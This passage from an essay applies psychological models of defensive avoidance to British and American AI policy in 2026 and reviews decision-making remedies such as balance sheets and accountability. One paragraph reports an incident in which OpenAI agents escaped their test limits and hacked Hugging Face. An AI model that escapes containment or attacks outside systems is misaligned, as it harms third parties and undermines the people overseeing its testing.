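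However, no single person was responsible for the whole delay. Burnham inherited it, and a new prime minister may wait for reasons unrelated to a predecessor's.

Other conduct fits defensive avoidance poorly. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked the Institute to publish its alarming letter. He also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about how worried they were, and created a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair himself. People who avoid reminders of a danger do not usually publicise it, and someone trying to escape responsibility would be unlikely to chair the committee. Business Quarter adds that he accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the 2027 summit. These public acts cannot show what he or anyone else in the government privately feared or hoped.

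Policymakers also have practical reasons to put international principles first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) warns that Britain does not know on what terms it will have access to those models. It points out that the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. A minister might worry that a strict law would put such access at risk.

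The same dependence can also justify a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts this among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Others include the lack of a duty to report incidents and of a power to halt a model's release. People who have thought carefully about Britain's position can therefore disagree about whether to legislate now.

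#### Confidence in existing safeguards

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of another parliamentary committee asked the government whether it still considered the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient. Her question is a good test for defensive reliance on companies, because the incident was new evidence against the government's existing arrangement.

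Later that autumn, Narayan said at the Labour Party's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

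John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this was an overstatement. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but is probably not committing a crime. A ban on training in Britain would also do nothing about a dangerous system trained elsewhere.

Someone who was bolstering would be likely to overstate their confidence in a safeguard, but politicians defending a policy at a party conference often do the same. The government's later conduct is more informative. Within two months, the prime minister was telling parliament that the world was short of safeguards. If ministers had generally been bolstering, the model would predict more resistance to the Institute's bad news.

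#### Acting quickly when there is a plan

The government responded much faster to a different danger. On 27 November, hackers who appeared to be using AI tools attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that officials followed a well-rehearsed plan and took services offline to protect people's data. By the following Monday, he had ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences.

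The officials acted quickly without being hypervigilant because they had worked out their response in advance. A simpler explanation for the contrast with the AI bill than Witte's model is that the government runs the department's computers and can switch them off without asking anyone, but has no such control over a model in California. The contrast could also fit Witte's prediction that governments act when they believe they have an effective response.

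### President Trump's statements

President Donald Trump's public position on AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* that he had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. Three weeks later, he set up a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

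A policymaker who calls the danger a hoax is answering "no" to the flow chart's first question, whether the risks of not changing course are serious. One who worries about China is answering "yes" to the second, whether the risks of changing course are serious. Someone who moved from the first position to the second would have gone from unconflicted adherence into conflict.

That ease is a reason for caution, because the model has a pattern for almost any position a politician could take and can therefore describe nearly any sequence of statements afterwards. Trump was also speaking to different audiences in the months around a congressional election. His statements show what he was willing to say to them, but they are not a sound basis for judging how he was coping with the danger or whether he felt any conflict about it.

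### Laws as evidence against general avoidance

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares them, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in the Illinois law.

| State | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
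| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws suggest that lawmakers do not generally respond to warnings about AI by avoiding the subject. To pass them, legislators had to study the risks, negotiate over details and vote. California's legislators also had more to lose than most if the leading AI companies objected, because several of those companies have their headquarters in the state.

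The laws are weaker evidence of vigilance. They mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing and report what goes wrong, and a legislator may have seen no serious risk in voting for that. In Janis and Mann's model, such a vote would be unconflicted change. The laws mostly leave open the hard choice of whether to stop a company from building a system that could be both very profitable and very dangerous. Some legislators may also have felt that a modest law had dealt with the problem, which would make it easier to stop thinking about it.

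The number of failed bills is weak evidence of avoidance. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023 and enacted 14. Many of the new laws covered narrower subjects, such as police use of AI or fake videos in political advertisements. A bill can fail because its sponsors wrote it badly or the session ended, even if everyone involved was willing to discuss the danger.

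The laws therefore rule out only the broadest claim, that policymakers as a group avoid warnings about AI. Individual legislators may still avoid these warnings, including some who voted for the laws because their party asked them to.

### Interests, lobbying, ideology and doubt

A government may decline to restrict AI because it expects to gain more from the technology than it would lose. A minister who calmly accepts some risk for the sake of growth has no need to avoid reminders of the danger.

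Companies also try to influence policy. In the letter about the OpenAI incident, the committee chair objected that the head of a public research agency, once the prime minister's adviser on AI, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. Such links could lead a government to rely on companies even if no one is afraid. But companies don't always lobby against rules. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham says he had heard from people in the AI laboratories that governments needed to intervene. Anyone who explains policy by lobbying therefore has to specify which rules the companies wanted and whether they got them.

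The survey of local officials provides good evidence that ideology influences views on AI regulation. Democrats and Republicans had similar views about most of AI's risks and benefits, yet Democrats consistently supported regulation more. Their disagreement over policy therefore probably reflects general attitudes to government more than a difference in willingness to face the danger.

Policymakers may also have reasonable doubts about the warnings, because experts disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They broke each argument into its premises and sorted these into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and compared the reasoning behind them in pairs.

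The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. A minister who finds LeCun more convincing has a reason for inaction other than defensive avoidance.

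The guests on the podcast were not policymakers, and Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons people give for their opinions may differ from the ones that formed them. A minister who could not bear to think about the danger might well quote LeCun too, but she would treat the other side's evidence differently from how an honest doubter would. For instance, she might read every optimistic forecast herself and have her staff summarise the pessimistic ones.

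### A new option from OpenAI

A more direct test would be how officials respond when someone offers a new solution. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

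This gives our minister a possible middle course between doing nothing and passing a bill that might drive companies away. If she had been avoiding the subject because she saw no such course, the conflict model predicts that she would start reading her briefings again. A colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary would have no new reason to read his briefings.

The proposal came on the same day that the Institute published its warning and Burnham appeared in parliament. If officials paid more attention to AI that week, they may have been responding to the warning, to the proposal or to each other. Researchers would have to ask them whether they had become more worried, more hopeful or both.

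The proposal may not raise hopes for long, because companies would need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with others on the idea. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. A minister whose hope depended on verification would have reason to doubt the proposal in this form, though Kaplan's offer also gives her reason to expect a better one.

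## Procedures meant to restore careful deliberation

Janis, Mann and their colleagues also designed procedures to help people think carefully under stress. Each procedure acts mainly on one of the conditions that lead to poor decisions, so a helper needs to know which condition applies. For example, it will not help to give more time to a patient who has given up, or to encourage one who has to answer in ten minutes.

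| What gets in the way | Procedures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of hope | A new source of help, the balance sheet, decision aids | Trials with gym members and patients |
| Unnoticed excuses | Listing the excuses, role-playing an outcome, self-affirmation | Experiments, many of them with smokers |
| Too little time | Stress inoculation, courses in decision making | Trials with surgical patients and school students |
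| Shared responsibility | Impartial leaders, assigned critics, accountability | Laboratory experiments |
| | Second-chance meetings | Advice only |

### Hope and the balance sheet

The most direct way to restore hope is to offer real help. The man with the aneurysm might reopen the surgeon's letter if his doctor found a hospital that repairs arteries in a different way. When a helper has nothing like this to offer, the balance sheet can at least show whether the person has overlooked an option. It is a written grid, which a person usually completes with a counsellor:

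1. The person names every option under consideration, and the counsellor asks about others.
2. For each option, the person writes down the practical gains and losses for themselves, the gains and losses for people close to them, whether they would approve of themselves, and whether others would approve of them.
3. The counsellor points out boxes with few entries and mentions things that people in the same position often forget.
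4. The person rates the importance of each entry and then ranks the options.

Changing Minds' *Decisional Balance*, a guide to persuasion, explains that the other people who matter include those with the power to reward or punish, as well as family and friends. The rows on approval are useful because shame or pride may influence people who don't count either as a reason. The man might discover that he dreads telling his daughter he refused treatment. The sheet also makes bolstering harder, because he has to write down the losses of the option he prefers.

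Michael Hoyt and Janis tested the balance sheet in 1975 with women who had signed up for an exercise class, and researchers ran a similar experiment at a fitness centre in 1997. In the later study, the researchers telephoned two groups of members and had one complete a balance sheet about exercising there and the other complete one about smoking. A third group received no call. The researchers secretly recorded attendance for four weeks before the calls and eight weeks after them. Attendance held steady in the group that completed the exercise sheet but fell in the other two. The smoking sheet is a good control because it shows that a friendly telephone call alone was not enough to maintain attendance.

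However, the gym members had already decided to exercise, and they were not avoiding anything very frightening. The experiment shows that a balance sheet can help people stick to a choice, which Janis and Mann also predicted, but not that it helps them make a better one.

Decision aids, which many hospitals now use, are closer to the man's situation. They set out a patient's options and the likely results of each. *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid* reports a randomised trial with 98 patients who had a lung nodule, a small spot that may or may not be cancer. Of the patients a nurse guided through a decision aid, 26.7 percent had none of the recommended tests, compared with 51.1 percent of the control group. These percentages fit two groups of 45, so they seem to leave out eight patients. The supported patients also had less decisional conflict in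 the medical sense, meaning they felt less uncertain.

This looks like a reduction in avoidance, though some patients may have skipped the tests because they misunderstood them. The trial combined information with a nurse's attention, and either could have caused the change.

Decision aids have had less effect on what patients do over longer periods. *Shared decision making for patients with type 2 diabetes* compares its own results with those of three earlier trials of decision aids for diabetes drugs and statins. The aids consistently improved patients' knowledge. In one statin trial, patients who used the aid were more likely to report taking their medicine after three months (odds ratio 3.4), but the other two trials found no difference after six months. Understanding a choice may be enough for someone to attend a single appointment, but taking a tablet every morning also depends on habit,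 cost and side effects.

### Making people aware of their excuses

People who are bolstering may not need more facts. *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* describes a survey of 186 Australians in which smokers knew as much about the effects of smoking as everyone else but agreed with more rationalisations for it. The smokers rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than non-smokers rated theirs, but lower than the average smoker's.

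Reed and Janis (1974) designed the awareness-of-rationalizations technique for such people. A counsellor first invites the smoker to talk frankly about smoking, then goes through a list of common excuses and asks which ones he or she has used. The smoker then watches films about the dangers. This order matters because smokers who have just recognised an excuse as their own should find it harder to use against the film. In Reed and Janis's experiment, smokers who had gone through the list felt more vulnerable to lung disease and accepted the films' warnings more readily than those who had not. This is good evidence that the technique reduces resistance to a warning, but not that people gave up smoking.

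Some excuses may matter more than others. Tobacco in Australia's *What we know about how smokers are persuaded to attempt to quit* describes research on four sets of beliefs that smokers use to play down their risk. Smokers who held these beliefs were less likely to intend to quit, and beliefs that smoking is "worth it" were especially common among those with no plans to quit. Such beliefs may keep people smoking, or people may adopt them after deciding to keep smoking.

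A counsellor should also be careful about what counts as an excuse. "Everything causes cancer these days" is false, and a counsellor can say so. A smoker who says he would rather have a shorter life with cigarettes than a longer one without them may be stating a preference, though this is suspect if he takes every other risk to his health more seriously.

#### Acting out the consequences

Janis and Mann tried a more emotional method in 1965 with 26 young women who smoked. Fourteen of them played a patient whose doctor tells her that she has lung cancer and needs an operation. They improvised scenes of waiting for the results, hearing the diagnosis and arranging the hospital stay. The other 12 listened to a recording of one of these sessions. Two weeks later, the role players reported smoking 10.5 fewer cigarettes a day on average, and the listeners 4.8 fewer. A difference remained after 18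 months.

The groups were small and the women reported their own smoking, but the comparison was strict because both groups heard the same frightening story. Playing the patient seems to have made it harder to think of lung cancer as something that happens to other people.

If the model is right, the method could backfire for someone who sees no safe option. The women in the smoking experiment could all reduce their risk by smoking less, but a man who sees no safe option would only become more frightened by acting out his own death, and might avoid the subject even more. For a choice between several options, Janis and Mann suggested that people imagine themselves some time after choosing each one and describe how things turned out. The man would act out his life a year after having the operation, and then a year after declining it. The smoking experiment did not test this version, because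 the women acted out only one future.

#### Self-affirmation

Self-affirmation, a later approach, has people think or write about something they value, such as their family or religion, before they receive a warning, and does not challenge their excuses. The idea is that people can more easily admit they have been foolish about one thing if they have just been reminded of their worth. Social Science Space's *Restoring Self Worth Encourages Healthy Behaviors* (2015) reports that 59 percent of factory workers who did such a task then took a leaflet on giving up smoking, compared with 37 percent of those who did not do the task.

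In another experiment, at a soup kitchen, the people who stopped to look at flyers about health benefits were more likely to take one if they had affirmed themselves (nearly 80 percent) than if they were in the control group (36 percent). These figures leave out people who walked past, so the two groups may not have been comparable if the task also changed who stopped. Taking a flyer is still a better measure of avoidance than most, because someone who wanted to avoid the subject would leave it behind.

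### Preparing before time runs short

People cannot fill in a balance sheet during an emergency, but they can do some of the thinking beforehand. In stress inoculation, a helper warns people about setbacks that are likely to follow a decision, recommends ways to deal with them, and gives realistic reassurance. This can take from ten minutes to more than 15 hours, either before the decision or shortly after it. For example, a patient who knows that the third day after an operation is often the worst is less likely to take the pain as proof that she chose wrongly.

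In an influential 1964 trial, the anaesthetist Lawrence Egbert and colleagues studied 97 patients having abdominal operations. They told about half the patients what pain to expect and taught them to relax, breathe deeply and turn over in bed. These patients needed about half as much painkiller as the others and were ready to go home 2.7 days sooner on average.

In *Reduction of psychological stress in surgical patients*, Langer, Janis and Wolfer (1975) tested the effects of warning and coping skills separately. Some patients facing major surgery were told what would happen and were reassured. Others learned to reinterpret worrying events, talk to themselves calmly and direct their attention selectively. A third group received both kinds of preparation, and a fourth received neither. Nurses rated patients who had learned the coping method as less stressed before the operation, and these patients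 asked for fewer painkillers and sedatives after it. The information had no significant effect on these requests.

This weakens the case for stress inoculation, since the warning is its most distinctive part. Egbert's patients were both warned and taught practical skills, so the skills may explain much of their faster recovery.

The successful coping method also resembles bolstering in that patients practised turning their attention to more comforting thoughts. It is therefore better suited to people whose operation is already booked than to people still choosing a treatment.

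#### The GOFER course

Mann and his colleagues created a course called GOFER to teach teenagers good decision making before they faced serious choices. The name comes from its five steps: clarify your *goals*, think of *options*, find the *facts*, consider the *effects* of each option, and *review* the choice before carrying it out. Students also learn what causes poor decisions.

Mann, Harmoni and colleagues (1988), in *Effectiveness of the GOFER course in decision making for high school students*, describe two evaluations, one with 12-year-olds and one with 15-year-olds. In both, students who had taken the course rated themselves higher as decision makers and reported better decision habits than a control group. Among the 12-year-olds, those who had taken the course also knew more about decision strategies. Mann and colleagues concede that the evaluation "fell short of an ideal test".

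One weakness is that the course may have taught students which answers to give. The measure had 30 statements on five scales, according to UBC Sauder's *Flinders Adolescent Decision Making Questionnaire*. One scale, "Cop Out", included the statement "I don't like to take responsibility for making decisions." After several weeks of learning that responsible people make their own decisions, a student would know how to answer that, whether or not he had changed. Greater confidence is also ambiguous, since people who bolster are confident too. A better test would have given trained and untrained students the same difficult choice and recorded what they looked up before making it.

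A later career course for school students reduced career indecision and defective coping patterns when their regular teachers ran it. The evaluation included a waiting-list group of 118 students who took the course afterwards, but it too relied largely on students' self-reports.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Members of a group can each assume that someone else has checked the plan. Janis made nine recommendations for preventing groupthink, based partly on how American officials planned the Marshall Plan and handled the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders should ask every member to act as a critic, accept criticism of their own views, and avoid stating a preference at the start. Outside experts should attend meetings and challenge the core members, and at least one member should argue against the majority whenever the group compares policies. Separate groups should work on the same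 problem under different leaders. After provisionally agreeing, members should hold a "second-chance" meeting to express any remaining doubts before making a final choice.

Janis drew these rules from cases he already considered successful, so those cases cannot also test the rules. In *Alive and well after 25 years* (1998), Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink and found fairly consistent support for impartial leadership. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups tended to go along with a directive leader who stated a preferred solution early, even though members privately agreed with it less. Esser also found some support for methodical procedures, but none of the 11 studies tested a second-chance meeting.

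Assigning a critic has had mixed results. In experiments, devil's advocates, who argue against a plan because they were told to, sometimes led group members to bolster their original view. Groups with a member who sincerely disagreed came up with more and better solutions. A leader who wants criticism should therefore look first for someone who really has doubts. Arthur Schlesinger had doubts during the Bay of Pigs meetings, but according to Janis, Kennedy did not call on him at the most important one.

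#### Naming someone who will answer for the decision

Making people accountable is the most relevant remedy for buck-passing. In a 1991 experiment that Esser describes, Marceline Kroon and colleagues asked groups to play prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Some participants expected to answer for the decisions individually, some as a group and some not at all. Accountable groups, especially those whose members were individually accountable, found it harder to agree but made better and less risky decisions. In a second experiment, accountability had similar effects on discussion among men but not among women.

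Kroon and colleagues argued that accountability should help groups that are avoiding a feared failure, but not groups that are overconfident about a great success. The distinction is useful for AI policy because a government might neglect a danger out of fear or because it expects enormous profits.

Accountability can also add to the stress that caused the problem. Marlene Turner and colleagues told some groups that a video of their discussion would appear in training classes if they did badly. Close-knit groups under this threat made poor decisions, but did better if they had an excuse for a possible failure. The two findings are compatible if people are accountable for how they decide rather than for every bad result. For example, an official can be responsible for reading the evidence and bringing the matter to a vote without guaranteeing a good result.

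### A balance sheet for a legislator

Suppose a legislator sits on a committee that is considering advanced AI. Under a licensing rule, companies would need permission before releasing their most capable models. Under a reporting rule, they could release the models freely but would have to tell a regulator about serious failures. The committee could also wait. She thinks each option is risky, and she has begun to leave the briefings unread. An adviser helps her to fill in this sheet:

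| | Licensing rule | Reporting rule | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses for her | Influence over a major law, but a long fight with the companies | A quick success, but blame if she could have prevented an accident | A quiet year, but the most blame after an accident |
| Gains and losses for others | Officials can stop a dangerous release, but useful medical tools may arrive late | Officials learn about failures, but only afterwards | No new costs for companies, but the public may never hear about failures |
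| Her own approval | She has acted on a danger she believes in, perhaps too soon | She has made an honest start, unless she means to stop there | She can respect herself only if she is waiting for something specific |
| Approval from others | Safety groups are pleased, and her party's leaders are not | Most colleagues agree, but safety groups call it weak | Companies are pleased, but worried voters are not |

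The sheet does not tell her how to vote. A colleague who worries less about accidents could write the same entries and weight them differently. Suppose she leans towards the reporting rule. The adviser then has her add five lines:

| Entry | What she writes | What it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Missing option | "Ask the regulator by 1 March whether we could license only the few most capable models." | Giving up the search |
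| Reason to switch | "I will support licensing if a company hides a serious failure." | Bolstering |
| Review date | "The committee votes on licensing on 1 October, whatever we know by then." | Procrastination |
| Person responsible | "I will present the reports and call the vote." | Buck-passing |
| Likely setback | "A company will threaten to leave in the first month. Ask for its figures before changing the rule." | A panicked reversal |

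The first entry gives her a reason to read the next briefing, since a narrower licence might avoid many of the drawbacks of a general one. She writes the second before any scandal, so if a company later hides a failure, she will find it harder to decide that the failure was not serious.

A date in a notebook is easy to move, so the legislator could have the reporting rule expire a month after the review unless the legislature renews it. Doing nothing would then also have a consequence. The person responsible needs the power to call a vote, because a junior official without it would only be someone to blame. If the legislator might lose her seat before October, the committee should name a successor now.

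This sheet combines several procedures that were tested with patients, smokers and students. The trials did not involve legislators, so using it in a legislature is only a suggestion, though a committee could easily try it.

### When prospects are poor

A critic could object that raising hope is dishonest when no good option exists, and that it may encourage people to wait to be rescued. For example, a minister who hears that a technical solution to AI control is close might drop a bill she would otherwise have passed.

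The objection is valid for cheerful predictions, but people can have a reason to search without expecting a good result. The adviser can honestly promise the legislator an answer without predicting what it will be: "I don't know whether a narrower licence would work, but the regulator can tell us by March." Offering a specific source of help may also work better than general encouragement, which did not make participants more hopeful in the Yale experiment on nuclear war.

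If the regulator replies that a narrower licence is impossible, the adviser should tell the legislator and stop presenting the search for a better option as promising. She still has to compare the three options she started with. The balance sheet is useful for that too, and so are the coping skills that helped surgical patients, since they don't depend on finding a better option.

### When analysis becomes delay

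These procedures also take time, so someone could use them to put off a decision. A committee can always ask for another expert or hold another meeting to reconsider its choice. Janis acknowledged that open criticism might lead to long debates when a crisis requires an immediate solution. Esser describes a 1994 experiment by Richardson in which groups with less directive leaders mentioned more facts but took longer to decide.

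The legislator can decide whether more analysis is worthwhile by asking whether it could change her vote. Suppose a six-month study of licensing has a 10 percent chance of doing so, and that a better vote would prevent £500 million of harm. On these invented figures, the study is worth

0.1 × £500 million = £50 million.

If a decision maker expects that waiting six months for a study without any rule in place will cause £80 million of harm, she should vote now. If a reporting rule is already in force and reduces the expected harm from waiting to £20 million, she can wait for the study. A modest early rule can therefore allow time for careful thought about a stricter one.

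The decision maker could still cheat by exaggerating the chance that the study will change her mind, so the adviser should ask her beforehand which result would make her vote differently.
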